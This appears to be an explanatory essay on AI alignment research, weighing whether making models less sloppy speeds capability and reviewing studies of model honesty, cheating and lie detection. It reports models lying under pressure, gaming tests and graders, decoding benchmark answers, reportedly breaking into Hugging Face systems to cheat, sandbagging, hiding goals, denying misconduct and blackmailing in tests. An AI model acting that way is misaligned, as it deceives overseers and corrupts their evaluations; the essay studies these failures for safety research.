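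Towards_Keeperhood suggests that some aspects of intelligence matter more for solving alignment than for building superintelligence, and likens them to wisdom rather than raw intelligence. A wise AI might tell its developers that its way of thinking is badly suited to alignment, and that they should stop scaling and spend some years on the problem with very smart people. But Towards_Keeperhood thinks even these aspects are so central to capability that research on them shouldn't be published, and wouldn't publish belief propagation either.

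Demski compares reliability work to that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety thinker who responded to AI risk by teaching people to reason better. Better reasoners can do harm as well as good, and Demski finds it very plausible that the movement Yudkowsky created has sped up AI overall. Yet without Yudkowsky there might be almost no AI safety field. Work that speeds up AI could therefore still be worthwhile, but it's unclear whether Yudkowsky's was, since nobody knows how AI would have developed without his movement.

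### Why the gain might come anyway

Even if reducing slop is good on balance, safety researchers may not need to do it. Byrnes points out that something about AI has to improve before superintelligence can exist. Byrnes expects that improvement to involve better extrapolation, and thinks a system that extrapolated badly would hardly count as superintelligent. If so, capability researchers will eventually find out how to improve extrapolation, and the world will get the benefits and harms whatever safety researchers do. Safety researchers "might as well sit tight" and do something else useful in the meantime.

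Byrnes doubts that getting good AI assistants earlier would give people the benefit of more time to use them before superintelligence arrives. Suppose AI would otherwise learn to extrapolate well in year 10 and reach superintelligence in year 11. If a breakthrough moves the first date to year 4, the second probably moves to year 5. People still have only one year with the better assistants, and they have six fewer years to prepare.

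The result would be different if there were a second bottleneck, unrelated to extrapolation, that took years to clear. Suppose superintelligence also requires hardware that nobody will have until year 11. Then a breakthrough in year 4 gives people seven years with the better assistants instead of one. Byrnes accepts this reasoning but can't think of a plausible second bottleneck.

The obvious candidate is computing power. Byrnes thinks the world already has far more of it than superintelligence needs, so more hardware wouldn't change much. Byrnes acknowledges that many people disagree, but suspects they would also say that more computing power is the only way to make AI better at extrapolating. Both improvements would then depend on the same hardware.

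This last step is weak because computing power could be a second bottleneck. A better training method might improve extrapolation on today's hardware, while superintelligence might still need much more hardware. A strictly enforced legal limit on training the largest models would also hold back superintelligence while people used the AI they already had. So the argument depends a lot on what someone expects to limit AI progress over the next few years, and policy could change that.

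The argument also depends on which systems become dangerous. In other comments from the same period, Byrnes says that people built up human knowledge concept by concept and then handed it to language models "on a silver platter". Byrnes doesn't expect that the models can build something similar themselves without a major change in how AI works. Taken alone, this might suggest that making language models less sloppy is fairly safe, because the danger will come from some other kind of AI. Byrnes could reply that any fix good enough to help with the hardest alignment questions would itself be the major change. Language models have also produced a lot of original mathematics since Byrnes wrote, so it is less clear that they face such a limit. If they don't, making them less sloppy is more directly a step towards superintelligence.

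### The timing arithmetic

In Bagiński's reconstruction, Demski argues that AI will eventually be able to speed up safety research a lot, but by default this ability will arrive at about the same time as dangerous abilities, which leaves little time to use it. It could therefore make sense to bring the useful ability forward, even if doing so also brings the danger forward. The trade of three days for one, mentioned in the previous section, was Bagiński's.

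A simple calculation shows when this pays. Suppose people do 1 unit of safety research a day until AI help arrives on day *H*. From then on they do *r* units a day, until dangerous AI arrives on day *D*. The total is

*H* + *r*(*D* − *H*).

Now suppose a project brings the help forward by *x* days and the danger forward by *y* days. People work alone for *x* fewer days, and the period with AI help changes by *x* − *y* days. The total therefore changes by

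*r*(*x* − *y*) − *x*.

This is positive only if *x*/*y* is greater than *r*/(*r* − 1). If AI help makes research five times as fast, the help has to arrive more than 1.25 days sooner for each day sooner that the danger arrives. The table gives the change in total research when help arrives three days sooner.

| Danger arrives sooner by | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 5 | *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
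| 1 day | 0 | +1 | +7 | +17 |
| 2 days | −1.5 | −1 | +2 | +7 |
| 3 days | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

With Bagiński's ratio and *r* = 5, the project gains 7 units. With Byrnes's ratio, it loses 3 units however good the AI help is, because the period with help is no longer than before and people have lost three days of working alone. This is the hibernation argument in numbers. But if AI help is very good, the trade only has to be a little better than one to one. At *r* = 10, a trade of three days for two is enough.

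If capability researchers would soon have made the same discovery, *x* and *y* shrink together, and a good project is still good. So the claim that the gain will come anyway is a reason for safety researchers to work on something else, but it doesn't show that reliability work does harm. To show harm, Byrnes needs the claim that the gap doesn't get longer.

The calculation's biggest omission is false results that people believe. It counts a day of AI-assisted research as *r* units of progress whether or not the research is right. Suppose an AI produces five results a day, three sound and two false, and its users believe all five. If each false result cancels out one sound result, the net gain is 1 unit a day, no better than people working alone. If the AI flags the false results and its users discard them, the net gain is 3.

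Suppose the period with AI help would have lasted 100 days. If honesty raises *r* from 1 to 3 and brings both the help and the danger forward by three days, total research rises by 197 units, even though the trade is one to one. With help still arriving three days sooner, the project would be worthwhile even if it brought danger forward by 68 days. This example uses invented numbers and an AI that flags every false result, but it shows how Demski could accept Byrnes's ratio and still favour the work, because honesty might improve what people do with their time as well as change how much they have.

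Other omissions favour Byrnes. The calculation assumes that AI help arrives all at once and stays equally good. Towards_Keeperhood expects almost no useful alignment work from AI, apart from some mathematics, until a few months before AI progress becomes explosive. If so, there may be no earlier period of useful help to extend. The calculation also counts only research, but governments need time to pass laws and new researchers need time to learn the field. A faster AI assistant wouldn't fully make up for the lost time.

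### Better tools for everyone

Lucius Bushnaq, who studies what happens inside AI models, asked Demski what would stop people from using less sloppy models to speed up capability research just as much as safety research. Safety would then be at least as far behind as it is now, he argued, with less time to react. He anticipated the reply that the work might at least stop people from trusting false solutions, but he didn't think this benefit would outweigh the harm, because people who want reasons to feel confident can already find plenty.

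Demski replied that the work would very probably speed up capability research, but that comparing "safety" and "capability" on a single scale is too simple. Demski argued that there is no precise finish line, that human extinction would follow many human mistakes of different sizes, and that less sloppy AI would help everybody make fewer of them.

Demski illustrates this with a reckless teenager who is always running and will sooner or later run off a cliff. Magic shoes would make the teenager faster, but would also improve their reactions, perception of obstacles and even wisdom. With the shoes, the teenager might go over the cliff sooner or might be able to stop in time. Demski considers the decision difficult, but would hand over the shoes if the aim is for the teenager to reach adulthood rather than just to live as long as possible as a teenager.

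Bushnaq's question still applies to this example. A teenager who runs at 3 metres a second and takes a second to react covers 3 metres before starting to stop. If the shoes double the speed and halve the reaction time, the distance is still 3 metres. The shoes shorten it only if they improve reactions by more than they increase speed, which is a comparison of safety with capability. Wisdom is different, because a wiser teenager might stay away from cliffs. So Demski's case is strongest if less sloppy AI would change what companies decide to do, and Bushnaq's remark about confidence is a reason to doubt that it would.

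Demski also argues that comparing the effects on safety and capability matters less when other people are racing ahead regardless. If someone is already building superintelligence and will definitely build it first, then under some further assumptions it makes sense to give them whatever safety technology you have. The arithmetic supports this if the date of dangerous AI can't move, because *y* is then zero and getting useful help sooner is always a net benefit. But companies that would race anyway might still race faster with better tools, and Demski says that technology for reducing slop would almost surely improve capability in general. Demski admits that sharing it would do harm in the worlds where slop wasn't going to cause the disaster.

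As a compromise, Towards_Keeperhood proposes developing such ideas in secret, discussing them with a few trusted people, and taking them to the leading companies only if those companies are making a serious joint effort on alignment and have perhaps two to eight months left. Demski replies that by then training runs will be even more expensive and outsiders will find it even harder to have influence, so outsiders should start early. Towards_Keeperhood thinks an outsider could still get a company's attention by demonstrating a large efficiency gain on a small model.

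Another commenter thinks capability researchers will almost certainly have the same good ideas, because clever people join them every day.

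## Do models become more honest as they become more capable?

Byrnes advises safety researchers to wait, because he expects AI to become less sloppy as it gets stronger anyway. If models also become more honest as they become more capable, separate work on honesty adds little, and a method that makes a model more honest will probably make it more capable too. If they don't, companies could build much stronger systems that misreport their work as often as today's do, and somebody would have to work on honesty directly. Models might even become less honest as they get stronger, which would make that work urgent.

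Most of the evidence comes from studies that test a few dozen models for capability and some form of honesty, then check whether the same models do well on both. So far, more capable models seem to make fewer false statements because they have learned more facts, but they don't seem reliably more likely to state the facts they have learned. These comparisons reflect how companies have trained models up to now, so they don't show how a new honesty method would affect capability.

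### Truthfulness tests mostly measure knowledge

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. "Safetywashing" is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. The models it tested are now very old.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model, and used this sum as each model's capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results, so it gives a fairly good idea of how a model does on all 12 tests.

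Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. This is 100% if the rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0% if they are unrelated. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the last two, it is 90%. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low.

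Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about popular misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2% with capability, so a company could raise its score just by training a bigger model. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) recount in *The MASK Benchmark* that early language models instead did worse on TruthfulQA as they grew, because the larger ones repeated more misconceptions. The trend reversed with still larger models.

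By contrast, scores on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, had a correlation of −66.8% with capability, meaning that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. For calibration, Ren and colleagues replaced the capability score with accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The correlation between this accuracy and calibration was only 20.1%, but it rose to 95.5% with the Brier score as the measure of calibration, which also rewards accuracy. Chat models were generally worse calibrated than the base models they are built from, so some of the problem seems to come from later stages of training.

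The same split appeared in tests of ethics. More capable models tended to score higher at recognising moral considerations (a correlation of 82.2%) but lower at behaving well in text adventure games (−49.9%). Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of knowledge tend to correlate with capability and scores on tests of behaviour often don't, though they warn against assuming this without measuring it.

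They advise safety researchers not to work on problems that larger models will solve. Byrnes gives similar advice, and it seems right for plain truthfulness. The same advice would favour work on sycophancy and calibration, because making models bigger wasn't fixing either.

### Knowing the truth and telling it

TruthfulQA can't distinguish a model that doesn't know the answer from one that knows it and says something else. MASK, a benchmark from some of the same researchers, separates the two by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when nothing is at stake. The test has four steps:

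1. The researchers pick a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.
2. They put the model in a situation where telling the truth conflicts with another goal, such as serving the interests of an employer.
3. Separately, they ask the model about the claim three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no claims they also ask two related questions. If the answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief.
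4. Another AI model works out which position each answer takes, and a program compares the belief with the statement made under pressure.

A model counts as lying if its statement contradicts its belief, but not if it dodges the question or has no consistent belief. The honesty score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't lie, and the accuracy score is the share in which its belief is true.

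In early 2025, Ren and colleagues tested models with prompts that pressured them to lie. Among the best-known models, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The models often seemed aware that they had lied. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, its answers matched the benchmark's classification 83.6% of the time.

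The researchers then looked at training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, for 27 models. Its correlation was 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to lie more.

The negative correlation is less alarming than it looks, because a weak model can get a good honesty score by having few beliefs to contradict. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, lied in 13.1% of cases, the lowest rate in the study. But it made a clear honest statement in only 13.9% of cases, compared with 47.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Ren and colleagues excluded cases in which a model had no belief, the correlation weakened. When they also ran each prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied in any run, the correlation disappeared. The study is therefore good evidence that scale did not make these models more honest, but weak evidence that it made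 them less honest.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes a replication with newer models. The lab scored honesty only where a model had a clear belief and made a clear statement. This means a model can't score well by having no beliefs, but it also means the figures aren't comparable with the original ones. The table gives results for two families of models in order of size. "B" means billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

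| Model | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.1% | 50.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 52.4% | 59.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 48.1% | 66.6% |

Larger Qwen models were more accurate and less honest. The largest Llama model was the most honest of its family but not the most accurate. Across all 21 results the lab published, the rank correlation between honesty and accuracy is about 20%.

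The differences between companies were much larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally accurate (84.5% and 85.4%), but their honesty scores were 48.7% and 93.5%. Shanghai AI Lab suggests that Anthropic's alignment training explains Claude's score. This is plausible, but the lab couldn't test it because the models differ in many other ways. The lab also says that reasoning ability doesn't prevent dishonesty, and points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less honest when it reasoned before answering (69.0%) than when it didn't (74.2%). But Qwen 3 32B was more honest with reasoning (52.3%) than without it (45.3%), so reasoning has no clear effect on honesty.

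MASK is less informative about the failures that worry Greenblatt and Demski. Many of its prompts come from someone who wants the falsehood, such as a person requesting disinformation or asking the model to continue a draft that already contains false claims. A model that complies is too obedient, whereas an agent that hides skipped work is misleading the person it works for. A company could fix the obedience without affecting the hiding.

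A high MASK score also doesn't mean that a model is bad at deceiving people. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the imposter in a game of deception. Models with higher MASK scores won slightly less often, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. GPT-5 had a high score and was about average as an imposter.

### How much the correlations can bear

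*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four safety benchmarks for AI agents, gives some reason for caution about all these correlations. The benchmarks don't measure honesty, but they raise the same question of whether a safety score actually measures capability.

In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between MMLU and R-Judge scores when they used balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records. The correlation was 0.16 when they used specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels safe. Whether this kind of safety appears to improve with capability therefore depends on the metric, even when the models and their answers are the same.

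R-Judge's official score has a worse problem. A program that labels every record unsafe scores 0.690, which beats five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Small samples can also mislead. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between recognising safe records and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation between MMLU and specificity also shrank as they added models, from 0.85 with the first nine to 0.16.

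The 27 models in the MASK comparison are a larger sample, but they come from only five families, and models in a family share much of their training, so the −59.9% correlation is only a rough estimate. The contrast between honesty and accuracy is more reliable, because their correlations are far apart and the Shanghai results also show the two diverging.

### Why stronger models may keep guessing

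Some confabulation goes away as models become more capable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning, and facts like this have no pattern to learn. The researchers show mathematically that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A larger model trained on more data would get more birthdays right, but there will always be some it hasn't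 learned, and it could still respond to those with "I don't know."

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, blame how the field grades models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing. The model therefore maximizes its expected score by always guessing, however small *p* is.

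Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. Answering then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it does better to say "I don't know". At 90% confidence, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so the model should answer.

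Suppose a leaderboard compares two models that each know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions. On the other 30, a guess is right a third of the time. One model admits that it doesn't know those 30, and the other guesses.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Ordinary score | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that admits ignorance | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Model that guesses | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20 |

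The models know the same things, but under ordinary scoring the one that guesses looks more capable. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong scoring, with no credit for admitting ignorance. A company that picks the highest-scoring version of its model will therefore tend to pick one that guesses. This scoring problem also affects the research described above, because Ren and colleagues built their capability score from benchmarks that mostly reward accuracy alone.

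If Kalai and colleagues are right, models could guess less without learning new facts, as long as they can detect to some extent when they are likely to be wrong. This favours the view that honesty is separate from capability. But the argument is about incentives, and it doesn't show how much guessing would remain if the incentives changed.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models decline to answer when they should. It gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 with no definite answer. Some of these rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information. For instance, nobody can calculate a dog's dose of a drug at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing its weight.

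Model size made almost no difference to how well models declined to answer, with the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama performing about equally well. The reasoning training mentioned earlier made models worse at abstaining by 24% on average, though the researchers could compare only two models with versions that lacked this training. Giving the models more room to reason made them more accurate on reasoning tasks but generally even less willing to abstain.

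Kirichenko and colleagues also examined Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released copies from several stages of training. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, made the models abstain less often. This fits Kalai's explanation, since such rewards work much like an exam that marks answers only right or wrong.

Failing to abstain isn't always dishonest, because a model may not detect that a question has no answer. But *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable and still fail to abstain when it isn't. In those cases the models seem to lack honesty. All these models are more than a year old, and companies may have improved their training since.

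### Cheating among the models of late 2026

Much of the newest evidence is about cheating, which researchers also call reward hacking. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, defines it as exploiting a weakness in how a task is scored to get a good result without completing the task. Cheating rates don't measure lying, because an agent can copy from an answer key and admit it, or lie about how much of the work it did without trying to exploit the scoring. The press often confuses the two. For example, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* presents Gray Swan's cheating rates as a ranking of the most honest models.

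The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at both whether models cheat and whether they admit it. It asked models that had tried to cheat on its tests whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They didn't consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they reported the action but described it as allowed, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding. How often a model cheats therefore isn't enough to predict whether it will admit to cheating.

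Cheating rates vary widely among current models on Gray Swan's public tracker, launched on December 1, 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

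The seven models that cheated least in the tracker all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, including some that are much less capable than those companies' best. This suggests that a company's training methods matter a lot. But these companies also make the strongest models, so the tracker can't fully separate the effect of training from that of capability.

The ranking also depends on the test. In October the Center for AI Safety released its own test, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives a cheating probability of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest of any model, and 78% for Grok. Muse Spark 1.3 had the second lowest, 39%, so any OpenAI model in that comparison must have cheated at least 39% of the time. OpenAI's models have since improved, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 39% and 0.8%.

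AISI's figures show no clear trend across OpenAI's models. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the cheating rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, fell to 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and rose again to 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, based on 475 runs of each model. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks that how much a model cheats depends heavily on training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on raw capability.

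*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also found mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. The coding company Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models. More capable models also generally cheated more on a test called ImpossibleBench, except for Claude models, but they cheated less on another test, SpecBench. On a set of software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested.

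Differences in how hard the tasks are may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a model can properly do 60% of the tasks in a test and cheats on half of the rest, or 20% of all the tasks. A stronger model that can do 90% of them, and also cheats on half of the rest, cheats on only 5%. Its cheating rate is a quarter of the first model's, but it is just as likely to cheat on a task it can't do properly. On a harder test, where it could do only 60% of the tasks, its rate would rise to 20%. Rogero cites a study in which some models that didn't cheat on standard tasks started to do so on harder versions. False reports of success could also become more common on harder tasks, and Smyth and colleagues expect more of them on long and tedious tasks too.

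Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 falsely claims to have finished work less often than its predecessors. But companies change a model's capability and its training for honesty at the same time, so the improvement could come from either.

Rogero is more confident that stronger models cheat in more sophisticated ways. Early systems stumbled on simple tricks, such as steering a boat in circles to collect bonuses in a racing game. In March 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the encrypted answers online and decoded them. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. A falling rate of cheating would be less reassuring if the remaining cases looked like these, because skilled cheating is harder to detect and can do more damage.

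## Does making a model more honest help people catch its failures?

People who can't find a model's failures themselves can still ask the model about them. This only works if the model answers honestly, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to train models to do so. The results so far are fairly encouraging for finding problems, but they give people much less reason to trust a model that reports no problems.

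### A truth serum for AI

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) of Anthropic, in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, imagine a "truth serum" that turns any model into an honest version of itself. They suggest that a company could release the honest version in place of the original, or keep it in-house and question it about the original's flaws before releasing the original. More speculatively, they suggest that the honest version could judge the original's work during training, so that the original gets less reward for work it can tell is flawed.

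The second use should appeal to anyone worried about speeding up AI, because a company could learn about its model's failures without getting a better product to sell. A serum that made a model less capable, or unwilling to take part in harmless fiction, would be a poor product but might still be good enough for audits.

Even a method that made a model perfectly honest would reveal only what the model knows. Wang and colleagues count a false statement as a lie if the model generally knows better, even if it was confused when it wrote the statement. They chose this broad definition because it covers exactly the falsehoods that people could detect using only access to the model. It excludes mistakes the model makes because it doesn't know better.

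### Five kinds of lie

The researchers tested their methods in five settings where models lie. The first two use Claude Sonnet 3.7 as Anthropic released it, and the other three use models that researchers had trained to lie or hide something. MASK is the benchmark described in the previous section.

| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | States a falsehood to suit an assigned role | Answers correctly without the pressure |
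| Harm Pressure | Picks the wrong answer when the user seems to intend harm | Picks the right answer when the question is neutral |
| Password Lock | Gets maths problems wrong unless the prompt contains a password | Solves them with the password |
| Secret Side Constraint | Follows an instruction written in code and denies knowing of one | Obeys the instruction |
| Auditing | Exploits biases in the system that scores it, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and denies any hidden aim | Reveals the aim under some other kinds of questioning |

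Wang and colleagues banned "task-specific supervision", such as training a lie detector on labelled lies from the five settings or using the key to the code. Honesty matters most where people can't check the answer, and nobody would have such labels there. The researchers could use data on unrelated subjects, so they were testing whether honesty learned from that data would carry over to the five settings.

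The main training data started from about 10,000 prompts that told a model to deceive people, for instance by playing down dangerous car faults. In half of the examples, a user asks whether the model has deceptive instructions, and the model admits it. In the other half, the model has already deceived the user, for example by telling a driver with grinding brakes not to worry. When the user asks whether that was honest, the model says it wasn't.

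This training raised the average honesty rate across the five settings from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated material such as computer code had much less effect, so the gain didn't come only from the models forgetting how to lie.

The averages combine very different results. The best method achieved around 80% or more on MASK, Harm Pressure and Secret Side Constraint. The MASK result is the least surprising, because half of the training data resembles MASK. In the Auditing setting, which is closest to a real search for hidden goals, honesty training achieved only 36%, compared with 10% for prompting alone. The starting figure of 27% is also partly an artefact of how questions were selected. For Harm Pressure, the researchers kept only questions that Claude answered wrongly under pressure, so its honesty there started at zero.

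Password Lock shows that making a model more honest can look like making it more capable. The best method recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance, so the model did better at maths without learning any new maths. Hendrycks anticipated this, noting that lie detection might uncover hidden knowledge that people could use to make models more capable. This matters only if a model is withholding knowledge or ability, and a company would presumably want to know if its model was doing that.

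Wang and colleagues had less success with steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, got better results by spreading the change across many of a model's layers. Their method made all seven small models they tested more honest on MASK, and it beat single-layer steering in six of them. Llama 3.1 8B's honesty score, for example, rose from 20.8% to 38.0%. But they used a quarter of MASK to choose the method's settings, so their results provide little evidence of how well it works on lies that nobody has labelled.

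### What an auditor could rely on

Wang and colleagues also tried to detect lies after the fact. They asked a model to score how likely a transcript was to contain a falsehood. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

Just asking a model about its own transcripts scored an average of 0.82, even though three of the five models had been trained to lie or conceal something. A model that lies in one conversation apparently doesn't always defend the lie in another. The researchers made little effort to build a model that would, so a more consistent liar might be harder to catch. Honesty training and prompting raised the average to 0.88.

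An AUROC alone doesn't determine how many lies a detector will catch, because that also depends on how many false alarms people will accept. The table shows how many it would catch if the scores for lies and for honest statements followed bell curves of equal width and the auditor accepted false alarms on 5% of honest statements. The last column applies this to the batch of 100 research results from the second section, 40 of them flawed, and assumes the model knows about every flaw.

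| AUROC | Lies caught | Share of unflagged results that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 36% | 69% |
| 0.88 | 51% | 74% |
| 0.96 | 80% | 88% |

Without any flags, 60% of the results are sound. The earlier example assumed a system that flagged 80% of its flawed work, which would require an AUROC of about 0.96. Today's detectors would help, but a team that trusted every unflagged result would still accept about half of the flawed ones.

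Detectors are more useful for choosing what to read. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 statements are lies. At an AUROC of 0.88, the detector flags about 51 of the lies and 495 honest statements. Only about one flag in eleven is right, but a reviewer has 546 statements to read instead of 10,000. Wang and colleagues found that most of their detectors flagged about 5% of Claude's answers to ordinary requests, and some of those answers did contain errors. They think many may be "borderline useful" for this kind of monitoring.

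Asking a model directly about hidden goals has a similar weakness. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If models with hidden goals admit them 36% of the time, and models without them never claim to have one, a denial lowers that chance only to 6.6%.

An admission helps auditors much more if it is specific. In one test, a model admitted to recommending chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, which an auditor can check by asking for recipes. Auditors can also ask repeatedly. For the Auditing model, Wang and colleagues found that taking four answers with an honesty prompt worked about as well as taking one from a model with honesty training. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of four attempts will succeed 34% of the time.

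However, models sometimes admit to misconduct that didn't happen. After several users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, objected that asking a model about its own behaviour proves nothing. According to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, Breunig said that chatbots nearly always apologise, even when they made the right choice.

The Password Lock results give this some support. When the researchers had the model continue its conversations about maths problems, it conceded an error in 77% of cases where its answer was wrong, but also in 40% of cases where its answer was right. A concession therefore raises the probability of an error from 50% to about 66% if half the answers are wrong, and from 10% to about 18% if a tenth are. This is too weak to establish that an answer is wrong without checking it separately.

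### Rewarding confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a way to train models to report their own faults. After finishing a task, the model writes a second output, a "confession", about whether it followed its instructions. An AI judge rewards the confession only for honesty. In a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), the researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line where a model can collect a reward for reporting its own bad behaviour and still keep whatever that behaviour earned it. The training therefore gives the model little incentive to hide anything in its confession.

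OpenAI added confessions at random to its ordinary training tasks. The researchers then tested the model in unfamiliar situations where models sometimes cheat or make things up, using a different judge that looked for the misbehaviour each test was meant to provoke. In a test of deliberate underperformance, for example, the model had to confess that it had answered problems incorrectly.

GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well before this training, which improved its confessions only modestly. When the researchers examined the cases where it failed to confess, they found confusion or ambiguity but no deliberate omissions, both before and after training. So the training probably made confessions more thorough, but it is unclear whether it made the model more honest. This distinction matters less to someone who just wants to catch failures. However, on some tests the training made the model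 slightly more likely to confess to things it hadn't done.

One of OpenAI's experiments is more directly about failures that people would otherwise miss. The model had to write a certain number of words in each line, and a weak AI grader checked the result. At first the grader caught roughly half of the answers with wrong counts. It caught fewer as the model learned to fool it, but the share of wrong answers that the model confessed to rose to 100%. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment without confession training, so they can't say how much of the rise it caused. Counting words is also easy for a computer, so the result doesn't show whether a model would confess as reliably to a flaw in a research argument.

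### Whether the training carries over

A company can train a model to be honest using only a limited number of situations, and the worst failures may come in situations the training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem for other kinds of misconduct. Its tests give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

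Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that the AI explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much text reduced it to about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. These are quite unlike the tests, because the model faces no temptation itself, but they worked as well as the larger set of near-copies of the tests, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice made a big difference. Misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

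The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, while training on near-copies improved the test scores but not the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on near-copies risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone in tests but still misbehaved more often than later models in less familiar situations.

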